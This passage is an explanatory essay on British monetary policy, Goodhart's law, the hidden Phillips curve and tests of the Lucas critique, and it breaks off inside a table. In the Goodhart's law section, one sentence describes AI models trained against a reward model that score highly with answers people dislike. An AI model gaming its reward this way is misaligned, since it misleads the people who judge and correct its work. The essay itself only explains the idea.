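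The equation for narrow money did fairly well, with large errors in only two of its ten forecasts. Over the whole period narrow money grew by about 20 per cent, broad money by about 75 per cent and companies' broad money by about 100 per cent. This pattern is the best evidence that the reform was responsible, because the banks had begun to compete for interest-bearing deposits, which narrow money excludes, and companies held more of the large deposits than households did. Households' broad money stayed close to the forecasts until early 1973 and then outgrew them too. Hacche found this delay harder to explain.

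Interest rates were rising in these years, and the old equation implied that people would hold less money relative to their spending. They did so with narrow money, but broad money grew much faster than spending, which makes sense only if the interest paid on deposits had started to matter.

Other economists, Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis, suggested that the equations were sound and that the authorities had simply created more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche replied that the surplus should then have shown up in narrow money as well. It was also hard to see why companies with too much money were borrowing so heavily from the banks.

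Hacche then re-estimated the equations on data to the end of 1972 and added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, counting it as zero before the reform. The new equation for broad money predicted the next five quarters much better, with only one large error. But its other estimates also changed, and the long-run effect of a 1 per cent rise in income went from 0.45 per cent to about 1 per cent. The missing interest rate therefore explained only part of the break, and Hacche warned that five quarters of a new system might reflect little more than the transition to it.

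The Bank had some warning. Canada had abolished a similar cartel in 1967, and its broad money had then grown unusually fast. In February 1971 Charles Goodhart forecast a "very considerable jump" in lending to persons and advised his superiors to watch narrow money instead, because the reform would distort broad money by "possibly large and very uncertain amounts". The Bank toned this down in its paper to the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. It argued that lending ceilings had never had a detectable effect on broad money, so removing them should not have one either. Goodhart now thinks this might have been right had the cartel stayed. But the evidence on ceilings came from years when the cartel was also in force, so it could not show what would happen without either. Reasoning about what banks would do correctly predicted the direction of the change, but nobody could work out its size.

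### Goodhart's law

Goodhart stated the general lesson at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He called this Goodhart's law. In a later note, *Goodhart's law*, he described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, not deeper analysis. He had noticed that several countries had targeted whichever measure of money had been most closely related to incomes, and that the relationship then seemed to break down worst for that measure.

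Most people now encounter Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now apply it to exam results and hospital waiting times. AI researchers cite it when they train a model to score well with a reward model, which predicts human judgments, and the trained model earns high scores for answers that people do not like.

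Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique. In a longer formulation, quoted in Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), he makes much the same point as Lucas, that past relationships depended on the "particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities" and might not continue if the policy changed.

The change inside British banks nevertheless differed from Lucas's examples. When Lucas's households learn that an income supplement is permanent, their forecast changes, but "income" means the same as before. A British treasurer with the same forecasts and tastes in 1972 as in 1970 could still have moved money into a bank, because the bank was selling something new. The official statistics counted the new certificates together with the old deposit accounts. Broad money in 1973 was therefore a different mixture of assets from broad money in 1970, and the amount people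 held was less useful for predicting what they were about to spend.

Companies' forecasts of policy did play some part. Hacche thought that companies which feared a return of lending ceilings may have borrowed early and kept the money on deposit. That is a response to expected policy, as in Lucas's critique, but nobody knows how much of the growth it accounts for.

The distinction matters in practice. Lucas favoured clear, announced rules, but when a rule targets a particular measure, banks can also see exactly which kinds of business to relabel. Goodhart adds that once the authorities have published a target, they want to hit it and may ignore it when a bank makes the figures look better.

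The British break of 1971 to 1973 is an imperfect example of Goodhart's law as he worded it, because Britain had no published money target at the time. Davies (2012) reports in *The Evolution of British Monetarism* that historians disagree about whether the Bank was already working to an unpublished one. Either way, the banking reform would have been enough to break the equation.

### The corset and the published targets

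By November 1973 broad money had been growing at almost 30 per cent a year, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted it slowed without higher interest rates. Within days Goodhart came up with a scheme to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. A colleague named it the corset, because it would hide the flab without removing it. Goodhart remains proud of his paper on the scheme, which he says he wrote "in a deeply cynical spirit".

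The corset was in force for most of the period until June 1980. It put pressure directly on the broad money measure, and banks responded by moving business out of it. A company that wanted to borrow could issue a bill, a short-term IOU, which a bank guaranteed for a fee. Another company bought the bill instead of making a deposit. The borrower got its loan and the lender got an asset almost as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit, but the broad money statistics did not include the transaction.

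Britain had meanwhile adopted published targets. Davies traces them to the sterling crisis of 1976, when the Labour government needed to regain investors' confidence. Stockbrokers had been studying the money figures for some years, because fast money growth suggested that the authorities would soon raise interest rates. The figures therefore affected the market for government debt whether or not they were still related to inflation. This was closer to Lucas's mechanism, because investors had changed their forecasts in response to what they took to be the authorities' new rule.

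Margaret Thatcher's government went further in March 1980 and published targets covering the next four years. It chose £M3, which is broad money without deposits in foreign currency. The target range for growth was 7 to 11 per cent in 1980/81, falling to 4 to 8 per cent by 1983/84. In June 1980 the government abolished the corset. Business that had moved outside the banks to avoid it came back, and £M3 rose by about 8 per cent in July and August alone. Over the first target year it grew by 18 to 20 per cent.

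Inflation fell all the same, from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983, with interest rates high and the economy in a deep recession for much of that time. Anyone relying on £M3 would have concluded that policy was very loose. *The long road to 1981* describes the plan as "already in serious trouble" by the Budget of March 1981, with little support from senior officials at the Treasury or the Bank. The government raised the target ranges in 1982, and £M3 growth came closer to them for a while, then sped up again. Nigel Lawson, the chancellor, suspended the target in October 1985. He set one more, of 11 to 15 per cent, for 1986/87. When £M3 overshot that as well, he stopped setting targets for broad money.

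### Was the relationship stable after all?

Some econometricians deny that the demand for money ever broke down. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimated an equation for £M3 that shows no sign of a break from the 1971 reform. It also forecasts the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985 well if it includes the interest rate on the new high-interest chequing accounts. Ericsson, Hendry and Prestwich (1997), in *The Demand for Broad Money in the United Kingdom, 1878-1993*, added eighteen years of data to an annual model that two of them had built on data up to 1975. With suitable measures of the cost of holding money and of credit deregulation, the model's parameters stayed constant through two world wars, the reform and the inflation of the 1970s.

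If they are right, people's behaviour did not change much. They always compared the return on deposits with the return elsewhere, and the Bank's equation contained only half of the comparison. A simplified version shows how that could go unnoticed:

log *M* = terms for income and prices − *b* × (rate elsewhere − rate on deposits)

Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and that a cartel keeps deposits 2 points below the rate elsewhere. The last term is then −0.2 in every quarter, so leaving it out only changes the estimated constant. If competition then cuts the gap to half a point, the term becomes −0.05 and people hold about 16 per cent more money. The full equation predicts this increase with no change in its coefficients, but the equation without the deposit rate misses it entirely.

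This is a good reply to anyone who took the 1970s to show that the demand for money follows no pattern. It would have been less useful to the Bank in 1971, because *b* cannot be estimated from data in which the gap never moves. Hacche had tried two deposit rates in the equations for 1963 to 1971 and found no significant effect. The Bank could have known that a deposit rate belonged in the equation, but it could not have estimated the coefficient until after the reform. The term for credit deregulation has the same problem, since economists can measure a deregulation's effect on money only afterwards. Taylor's equation also needs the interest rate on a kind of account that banks did not yet offer on any scale when the government set its targets in 1980.

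A stable equation would not have rescued the targets either. If banks can raise £M3 by paying more on deposits, 10 per cent growth may mean that people are about to spend more or only that they have moved their savings, and a target for £M3 does not distinguish between the two. Goodhart had recommended narrow money in 1971 because it avoided this problem, but that changed in the 1980s, when banks began to pay interest on current accounts. Hendry and Ericsson (1990), in *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money in the United Kingdom*, had to account for an "explosion in M1".

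## How successful policy hides a relationship that still holds

In Lucas's examples, a relationship breaks because people's expectations change, and in Britain one broke because banks had begun to sell new products. A relationship can also disappear from the data when the policymaking institution understands it and uses it well, even though everyone else behaves exactly as before.

### A well-heated house

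The usual illustration, which economists credit to Milton Friedman, is a house with a good thermostat. The furnace burns a lot of oil on cold days and little on mild ones, and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. Someone who had only the records of oil use and indoor temperature would see no connection between them, and might switch off the furnace to save money.

Suppose we measure heating by the number of degrees it adds:

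indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + heating

heating = 20 − outdoor temperature + error

The error allows for an imperfect thermostat. If the standard deviation is 5 degrees for the outdoor temperature and 0.5 for the error, a regression of indoor temperature on heating gives a slope of about 0.01, although the true effect is 1. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through a similar system and shows that a regression which also includes the outdoor temperature gets both effects right. This works only because the errors change the heating without any change in the weather. With a perfect thermostat, heating would always equal 20 minus the outdoor temperature, and no regression could separate their effects.

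An economist who studies a central bank is usually worse off, because nobody has a thermometer for most of what the bank responds to.

### A central bank that offsets what it can

By the 2010s, inflation in the United States and Britain seemed to have little to do with how busy the economy was, and some economists concluded that the Phillips curve had weakened or disappeared. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, show that the same data could come from an economy in which the curve always holds:

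inflation = *β* × expected inflation + *κ* × output gap + shock

Inflation here is measured relative to the central bank's target, and *β* is slightly below 1. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without upward pressure on inflation. The shock is a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, which raises inflation at any given output gap.

The bank dislikes missing its inflation target and dislikes output gaps, so it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

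inflation² + *a* × (output gap)²

where *a* is the weight it puts on output. Suppose that it can choose the output gap by moving interest rates, and that it takes expected inflation as given. Raising the output gap by a small amount raises inflation by *κ* times as much. The first term then changes at a rate of 2*κ* × inflation and the second at a rate of 2*a* × output gap. At the best choice the two changes cancel out, so

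inflation = −(*a*/*κ*) × output gap

When inflation is above target, the bank wants output below potential.

This example leaves out expected inflation and uses a slope of 0.5, a weight of 0.25 and a shock of 1. If the bank does nothing, inflation is 1 and the sum is 1. To remove the inflation completely, the bank would need an output gap of −2, and the sum would again be 1. The rule gives an output gap of −1 and inflation of 0.5, which halves the sum. A shock of −2 leads to an output gap of 2 and inflation of −1. All such points lie on one downward-sloping line, so an economist who regresses inflation on the output gap estimates the bank's rule and gets a slope of −0.5, when the true slope is +0.5.

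Swings in demand would reveal the true slope, since they move output and inflation in the same direction. But the bank can offset both effects at once, and in this model it does so completely. Adding expected inflation back to the regression does not recover the true slope. McLeay and Tenreyro simulated 1,000 periods with textbook values and a true slope of 0.1275, and the regression slope was −0.17.

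Haavelmo's banks, which raised interest rates to protect their reserves, misled the statistician in much the same way. As in Lucas's argument, the estimated slope depends on the policy rule. If the central bank doubles the weight it puts on output, the slope in the example goes from −0.5 to −1. But unlike in Lucas's argument, no household or firm has changed its behaviour or its forecasts. McLeay and Tenreyro suggest that this may be a special case of Goodhart's law, although nobody here is evading a control.

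Real central banks misjudge the economy, and their decisions take time to work. Suppose that the output gap misses the intended level by a random amount. In the example, the regression slope becomes

0.5 × (variance of misses − variance of shocks) / (variance of misses + variance of shocks)

If the variance of the misses is nine times that of the shocks, the slope is 0.4, close to the truth. If the variances are equal, the slope is zero, and if the shocks have nine times the variance of the misses, it is −0.4. As a central bank gets better at its job, the curve would seem to flatten, disappear and then reverse, even though firms still set prices the same way.

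American history partly fits this explanation. McLeay and Tenreyro compared inflation with the unemployment gap, which is unemployment minus an estimate of its natural rate, so a normal Phillips curve has a negative slope. The slope was −0.94 from 1957 to mid-1971 and slightly positive from 1984 to mid-2007, when policy was more successful. It was also positive in the 1970s, which they attribute to oil shocks and the Federal Reserve's failures. Phillips fitted his original curve to data from years when Britain was on the gold standard, so this kind of policy could not have hidden it.

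However, actual policy may only partly obscure the Phillips curve. McLeay and Tenreyro also simulated the Bank of England's large forecasting model. The slope was negative under the best possible policy but still positive under an estimated interest rate rule. Del Negro, Lenza and colleagues (2020), in *What's up with the Phillips Curve?*, attribute the weak link between inflation and economic activity in the United States mainly to inflation's muted response to costs, and to a lesser extent to more forceful policy.

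### Acting on a missing correlation

A central bank that concluded from a slope of zero that demand has no effect on inflation would be making the householder's mistake, and it would stop offsetting swings in demand. In the worked example, a boom that took output 2 per cent above potential would then add one percentage point to inflation. If such booms and slumps were large compared with the supply shocks, the regression slope would rise towards 0.5, and the relationship would reappear in the data because the bank had stopped offsetting demand.

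Underestimating the slope can also do harm. If the true slope is 0.5, lowering inflation by one point requires an output gap of −2. A central bank that believes the slope is 0.1 expects to need a gap of −10, and may decide to tolerate the inflation.

Inflation and output would also look unrelated if the Phillips curve were truly flat, so a missing correlation is not evidence of a hidden relationship. To tell the two cases apart, economists need changes in output that did not come from the central bank's response to a supply shock.

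### Ways to find the slope

One method is to measure the supply shocks and include them in the regression, as one would include the outdoor temperature. The American economist Robert Gordon includes food and energy prices, import prices, productivity growth and the price controls of the 1970s. The method assumes that the list is complete. In the financial crisis of 2008, for example, credit problems may have raised prices and reduced output at the same time, and a model that omits them will get the slope wrong. Even with these controls, Gordon's estimate of the slope changed from −0.50 to −0.31 when he extended his data from 1962–1996 to 1962–2013.

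Economists can also use policy surprises, which are interest rate changes that the bank's normal response to the economy does not explain and which correspond to the thermostat's errors. Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters used them to estimate a much steeper curve than an ordinary regression gives. The method works only if the surprises are unrelated to supply shocks and large enough to affect output. On one standard measure, their standard deviation was 2.5 times as large before 1990 as it has been since, so better policy has left less variation for estimating the curve.

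Yilmazkuday (2026) finds in *Shock‐Dependent Phillips Curve* that American inflation and unemployment move in opposite directions after demand and policy shocks and in the same direction after supply shocks. McLeay and Tenreyro's account implies this pattern. But since 1990, inflation has responded less to unemployment caused by policy, which a Phillips curve that is hidden but unchanged does not explain.

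The other approach is to compare regions. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so if Texas goes into recession and Illinois does not, the Federal Reserve cannot offset the difference. The economist gives each region and each period its own constant in the regression. The period constants remove everything that affects all regions equally, including national supply shocks and the Federal Reserve's response to them. The remaining variation shows the slope only if local recessions do not coincide with local supply shocks. For example, if Texan restaurants became less efficient whenever Texas was in recession, the estimate would be wrong.

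### American cities and states

McLeay and Tenreyro applied the regional method to 28 metropolitan areas from 1990 to 2017, using core inflation, which excludes food and energy. In the pooled data, one extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.15 points less inflation. Adding a constant for each area and each year raised the figure to 0.38. Most of their national estimates for roughly the same years were between 0.01 and 0.20.

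Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, argue that many such comparisons are misleading. Unemployment is persistent, so firms in a region where it is high expect it to stay high for some time, and they restrain their prices for that reason as well. Regional regressions usually count this as part of the effect of current unemployment, whereas many national ones attribute it to expected inflation. The two slopes are related by

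regional slope = *κ* / (1 − *β* × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of a rise in unemployment that remains a quarter later. If *ρ* is 0.95 and *β* is 0.99, the regional slope is about 17 times *κ* even when policy hides nothing.

This objection weakens McLeay and Tenreyro's comparison but does not invalidate it. Hazell and colleagues note that national regressions that control for long-run expectations also measure the broader effect. McLeay and Tenreyro ran such a regression and got 0.17, less than half their regional figure. Successful policy could account for the difference, though the two regressions also differ in other ways.

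Hazell and colleagues built state price indexes for 1978 to 2018 from the records behind the official consumer price index. They used goods and services that firms sell locally, such as restaurant meals, because nationally set prices cannot respond to one state's unemployment. Their estimate of *κ* is only 0.0062. Rents respond about four times as strongly. Together, the two figures imply that a one-point rise in unemployment, if it persists as long as usual, lowers yearly core inflation by about a third of a point. This is close to McLeay and Tenreyro's result for cities and small enough to explain why inflation fell so little after 2008.

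The study also changes the usual account of the early 1980s. The Federal Reserve, under its chairman Paul Volcker, raised interest rates sharply, unemployment rose by about 5 percentage points, and core inflation fell from 10 per cent in 1981 to 4 per cent in 1986. Economists had taken this as evidence that the curve was steep then and flattened later. The state data seem to support that view if period constants are left out, since the estimated slope is then more than a hundred times as large before 1990 as afterwards. When the constants are included, the earlier slope is only about twice the later one, and the difference is not statistically significant.

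On these estimates, the rise in unemployment lowered inflation by about 2 points. Forecasts of long-run inflation fell by about 4 points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in core inflation. People came to believe that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low. This happened while unemployment was high, so the curve looked steep until expectations settled and flat afterwards. Most of the apparent flattening therefore came from a change in what people expected of policy, as one would expect from Lucas's argument. Policy that offsets changes in demand, as McLeay and Tenreyro describe, may have added to it.

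### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Before the pandemic, many economists believed the Phillips curve was flat, so they expected a tight labour market to have little effect on prices. Then inflation rose sharply while unemployment was low and vacancies were unusually high. Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, propose that the curve bends at around one vacancy per unemployed worker, so that inflation responds weakly when workers are plentiful and strongly when they are scarce. On this view, the labour shortage caused much of the inflation, and the central bank could bring it down without a severe recession.

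Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, looked for the bend in the Phillips curve using data from 19 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2024. When they included a constant only for each area, a 10 per cent rise in vacancies per unemployed worker was associated with an increase in yearly core inflation of about 0.09 points below the threshold and 0.45 points above it. When they added a constant for each quarter, which removes the effect of anything common to all the areas, the increase was about 0.12 points on both sides of the threshold, so the bend had come from something that affected all the areas at once.

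Beaudry and colleagues suspect that expected inflation explains the bend. In national data, the bend disappears when they control for households' or firms' expectations, but usually remains when they use professional forecasts, as Benigno and Eggertsson did. The professionals' expectations rose much less during the surge and were less accurate. Their typical error since 2018 was about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the University of Michigan's survey of households.

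The city comparison cannot settle the matter, because the quarterly constants remove national supply shocks along with national expectations, and would also remove a bend in the curve that exists only at the national level. *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (2025), which also uses metropolitan data, estimates a slope about eight times as steep after the pandemic began, but the evidence for a change is statistically weak.

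Expectations and supply shocks can both be part of the same explanation. Hazell (2024), in *Comment on “The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks”*, accepts that rising expectations were the immediate cause of the inflation, but something had to raise them. Chodorow-Reich (2024), in *Discussion*, explains how a supply shock could have done so. Suppose people expect half a point more inflation for every point they see now, and expected inflation feeds fully into prices. A shock that would have raised inflation by 1 point on its own then raises it by 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 points, even if the Phillips curve is completely flat.

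In Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy (not Autopsy) of the Phillips Curve* (2026), Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reports that, for Belgian manufacturers, the curve is three to ten times as steep when measured against firms' production costs instead of the output gap or unemployment. In normal times, costs hardly rise with output, so the ordinary curve is flat for a reason unrelated to successful policy. After the pandemic, shortages pushed firms to their capacity limits, costs jumped, and firms changed their prices more often. Lenzu's estimate of the weak link between output and costs covers 1999 to 2019, so it cannot show how much of the later inflation came from these changes. According to *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026), much of the euro area's inflation in 2021 and 2022 came from energy prices and supply chains, while demand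 and the labour market played a larger part in the United States.

The evidence favours supply shocks, amplified by rising inflation expectations, as the explanation for the surge in inflation, though for the United States this depends heavily on which survey of expectations one trusts. If the Phillips curve is as flat as pre-pandemic estimates suggest, unemployment alone cannot explain much of the surge. Economists still disagree about whether the labour shortage made the curve steeper, and Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, argues that policymakers should plan for a range of slopes when the evidence is not enough to determine one.

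The dispute affects what a central bank should do about the next supply shock. If the shock comes when workers are plentiful, a bank that believes the Phillips curve bends may expect inflation to fade without a large rise in interest rates. Beaudry and colleagues warn that if expectations drove the last surge, waiting could let high inflation become entrenched.

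## How large the breaks are, and why the tests disagree

Lucas's argument implies that the parameters of a relationship depend on policy, but it does not determine how far they move when policy changes. If a new policy rule changes a parameter from 0.92 to 0.88, the critique applies, but an adviser who kept using 0.92 would rarely notice. Economists have searched for such breaks since the 1970s and have often found none. They still disagree about whether the breaks are small or the tests are too weak to find them.

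### Stable and volatile prices in eighteen countries

Before he published the critique, Lucas compared countries in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973). His model, in which sellers see only their own prices, implies that extra spending raises output less where the price level is erratic. Using annual data for eighteen countries from the early 1950s to 1967, he estimated how much real output rose in the same year when total spending in money terms grew by one percentage point more than usual. The estimate was 0.91 points for the United States and 0.01 points for Argentina, where prices were far more volatile and almost all the extra spending went into higher prices.

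An Argentine government that used the American estimate would have forecast that 10 per cent more spending would raise output by about 9 per cent, while the Argentine estimate implied a rise of only 0.1 per cent.

But only Argentina and Paraguay had highly volatile prices, so the comparison depends on two countries that differed from the other sixteen in many ways besides monetary policy. Few governments also change policy by as much as Argentina's policy differed from that of the United States. Most later tests follow one country through a change of policy, which avoids comparing unlike countries but leaves a much smaller policy change to study.

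### A search for two breaks

The best-known of these tests looks for super exogeneity. A variable such as the money supply is super exogenous for an equation if the equation's parameters stay the same when the process that determines the variable changes. An econometrician first estimates an equation for policy, such as how the money supply changes from quarter to quarter, and looks for a date at which its parameters changed. They then estimate a behavioural equation, such as the demand for money, over the same years and check whether its parameters also changed. If only the policy equation's parameters changed, the econometrician concludes that the critique does not apply to the behavioural equation.

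Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, uses a small model to show why the second break should follow from the first. Leaving out random shocks, it consists of two equations:

price level = *a* × price level expected next period + *b* × money supply

money supply next period = *c* × money supply now

All the variables are in logarithms and measured from their normal levels. The parameter *c* belongs to the policy rule and tells people how long an unusually large money supply will last. If *a* is below 1 and people forecast rationally, the solution is

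price level = *b* / (1 − *a* × *c*) × money supply

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, a money supply 1 per cent above normal raises prices by 0.83 per cent. If the central bank changes its rule and *c* falls to 0.2, people expect the extra money to disappear quickly, so prices rise by only 0.56 per cent. An econometrician who finds a break in *c* should therefore also find one in the relationship between money and prices.

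In 1992, Carlo Favero and David Hendry published a test of this kind on the demand for money. According to Farmer, they found a break in the process for the money supply, but a money-demand equation with constant parameters still fit the whole period. The equation included expected inflation, so it should have broken if people's forecasts had adapted to the new policy. Favero and Hendry concluded that the assumption of rational expectations had failed.

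In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay, recording how each used it and what evidence it gave. They found "virtually no evidence" for the critique and numerous studies that rejected it for particular relationships. Their own example was British money demand, which other econometricians had also found stable once they measured the return on deposits properly. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the published tests, reports that the evidence for the critique disappears if one discounts studies with questionably specified models.

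Farmer accepts these results for the sake of argument but denies that they refute rational expectations. One possible explanation is that people forecast rationally in normal times and fall back on rules of thumb for a while after policy changes. Farmer prefers another, which applies when *a* is greater than 1. In that case, many different paths of prices are consistent with rational expectations, and they all satisfy

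price level next period = (1/*a*) × price level − (*b*/*a*) × money supply + surprise

If *a* is 1.25 and *b* is 0.5, the two coefficients are 0.8 and −0.4 whatever the value of *c*. The econometrician will therefore find no break in this equation, even if the central bank changes its rule and everyone forecasts rationally.

The explanation is possible, but it requires unusual conditions. In Farmer's example of a single market, there are many such paths only if supply falls or demand rises as the price rises. Something also has to determine which path the economy takes. Farmer proposes that people revise their forecasts by a fixed rule, and proves that these forecasts are rational with suitable parameters. This shows that the test can mislead, but not that it misled Favero and Hendry.

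### Models with and without expectations

Lucas criticized backward-looking models, which explained inflation and output by past values of inflation, output and interest rates. Many economists responded by building forward-looking models, which include people's forecasts explicitly. If the critique matters in practice, the forward-looking models should be more stable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared the two kinds on American data from 1966 to 1997.

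Estrella and Fuhrer first needed a change in policy, and they used the one in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Volcker changed the way it controlled interest rates. Their equation for the Federal Reserve's behaviour, estimated on earlier data, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points before the change and 1.85 points after it. The formal tests gave weaker evidence of a break, but Estrella and Fuhrer assumed there had been one because of what they knew of the events.

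They then estimated each model with one set of parameters for the whole period and with separate sets before and after 1979. For the backward-looking model, differences as large as those they found would arise by chance about 35 per cent of the time if its parameters had not changed. For a simple forward-looking model, the chance was about one in a hundred trillion. For a more flexible version, which allowed the shocks to persist from quarter to quarter, the chance was higher but still only 0.15 per cent.

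Forward-looking equations are therefore not guaranteed to be stable. But the simple model was poor even before 1979, when its predictions of inflation tended to fall as actual inflation rose. It failed the test because its constant terms had shifted, which means that average inflation and the average output gap differed between the two periods. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the constants change, the other parameters passed the test.

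The backward-looking model also failed the stability test when Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break, with a p-value of 0.019 and a break in the second quarter of 1983. They suggest two reasons why such a model might stay fairly stable when policy changes. The change may have been too small to matter, or people may forecast by a fixed rule that they do not revise in response to policy.

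### How far the parameters should have moved

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, supports the first of these reasons. The study calculates how much a backward-looking equation ought to change if the critique holds and people forecast rationally. In the simplest version, the central bank follows the rule

interest rate = *g* × inflation + *h* × output gap

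Spending depends partly on past conditions and partly on forecasts of output and interest rates, and prices depend partly on forecasts of inflation. An economist who leaves out the forecasts explains the output gap by last period's output gap, interest rate and inflation. The coefficient on last period's output gap is then

[*b*(1 − *u*) − *s* × *v* × *a* × (*g* − 1)/(1 − *w*)] / [1 − *b* × *u* + *s* × *v* × *h*]

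Here *b* is the persistence of output, *s* is how strongly spending responds to the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), and *a* is the effect of the output gap on inflation. The weights *u*, *v* and *w* measure how much people rely on forecasts of output, real interest rates and inflation instead of past values. If all three weights are zero, the coefficient equals *b* and policy has no effect on it.

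In the formula, *g* and *h* appear only in terms that include *s* × *v*. The policy rule can therefore change the coefficient only to the extent that expected interest rates affect spending. American data suggest that this effect is weak. If *s* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.5, doubling *h* from 0.5 to 1 raises the denominator from 0.930 to 0.955, and the coefficient falls by less than 3 per cent.

The table gives the coefficient under three policy rules, with *b* at 0.95 and both *s* and *a* at 0.1.

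| How far people look ahead | *g* = 1.1, *h* = 0.5 | *g* = 2.5, *h* = 0.5 | *g* = 2.5, *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*u*, *v* and *w* are 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Modestly (*u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.5, *w* = 0.3) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| A good deal (*u* = 0.3, *v* = 0.9, *w* = 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Almost entirely (*u* = 0.8, *v* = 0.9, *w* = 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The differences between the rules are about as large as the changes economists have estimated for the Federal Reserve. Rudebusch considers the first three rows broadly consistent with American data and the last implausible. In those three rows, the coefficient changes by at most 0.08. If *s* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the changes are considerably larger, and the last row goes from 0.55 to 0.13.

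The coefficient in the third row, the effect of last period's inflation on output, is less steady. It goes from about zero under the first rule to −0.16 under the other two. If inflation were 5 points above normal, an economist using the old equation would overestimate output by 0.8 per cent because of this change alone.

Rudebusch next used a more realistic quarterly model to test whether an economist would notice such changes in practice. In one experiment, he based the policy rules on John Taylor's estimates that the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. The model is stable only if this response is above 1, so Rudebusch raised the two figures to 1.1 and 2.1. He then simulated 120 quarters of data under each rule and repeated this 5,000 times.

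Rudebusch applied a Chow test to each sample. This standard test for a break estimates an equation once for the whole period and once for each half, and then computes

(extra squared error from using one set of parameters / number of parameters) / average squared error with two sets

A large ratio indicates a break. Economists usually set the threshold so that the test reports a break in 5 per cent of samples in which nothing has changed. In Rudebusch's experiments with forward-looking people, the parameters had changed, but the test typically reported a break in only about 6 per cent of samples, and in at most 15.8 per cent. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on spending, the test reported a break in 45 per cent of samples in one case and in fewer than 23 per cent in the others.

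Rudebusch argues that this result reflects small breaks rather than a weak test, since the average estimates under the different rules were close together. This would explain why economists found breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule but not in backward-looking models of the economy.

The experiments contain no constant terms, so they cannot show what happens when a central bank changes its target for average inflation. Rudebusch acknowledges this omission and calls the missing effect an "obvious" one of the kind Lucas described. Only the constant shifts in Lucas's example of steady inflation, and the constants were also what shifted in Estrella and Fuhrer's simple forward-looking model. Rudebusch's result therefore concerns how the economy responds to shocks, and it gives a government little assurance that the estimated relationships would hold if it raised inflation permanently.

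*Regime Shifts and the Stability of Backward Looking Phillips Curves* (Castelnuovo, 2006) applied a similar method to Sweden, which let its currency float in 1992 after years of keeping the exchange rate within a target zone. In the simulated economy, the central bank stops responding to the exchange rate, and its response to inflation rises from 1.52 to 2.20. The Chow test detected the resulting break in the Phillips curve much more often than would be expected by chance. But the coefficients changed so little that Castelnuovo doubts the break would matter much to a policymaker.

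### Tests that miss a real break

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super-exogeneity test to a simulated economy in which people forecast rationally and policy changes greatly alter the estimated relationships. In samples as short as those economists usually have, the test could not detect the effect. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's model imitates real economies poorly, and that few economists still used the simple consumption and money demand equations it tested. These objections are a fair reason to doubt that the breaks in real data are as large as Lindé's. They give less reason to trust the test, since it missed a large effect that was known to be present.

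Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a fault in the standard tests. Their simulated central bank raises interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation in the first period, and by 1.5 points in the second. Under the weak first-period response, higher expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, so people spend more and prices rise as they expected. Many paths of inflation are then consistent with rational expectations. Farmer's model has many such paths both before and after the policy change, but Lubik and Surico's has only one after it, so inflation behaves quite differently once policy changes. Rudebusch had ruled out this kind of change by raising the early response to 1.1.

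The new policy also makes the economy calmer. The typical error of a backward-looking inflation equation falls from 1.55 to 0.65. The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods, so it compares any change in the parameters with an average error that mostly comes from the turbulent years. A change that would stand out against errors of 0.65 is easy to miss when the average is above 1. To correct for this, Lubik and Surico divided the data for each period by that period's typical error and reran the test.

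They generated 20,000 pairs of samples, with 82 quarters under the old policy and 61 under the new, to match the data that economists usually have for the United States. The table shows how often the tests found the break in this experiment and in two variations on it.

| Experiment | Inflation, standard test | Inflation, corrected test | Output, standard test | Output, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
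| Response to inflation rises from 0.4 to 1.5 | 9% | 45% | 3% | 17% |
| The same, with 150 quarters in each period | 19% | 78% | 3% | 12% |
| Response rises from 1.5 to 2.5 | 10% | 23% | 6% | 16% |

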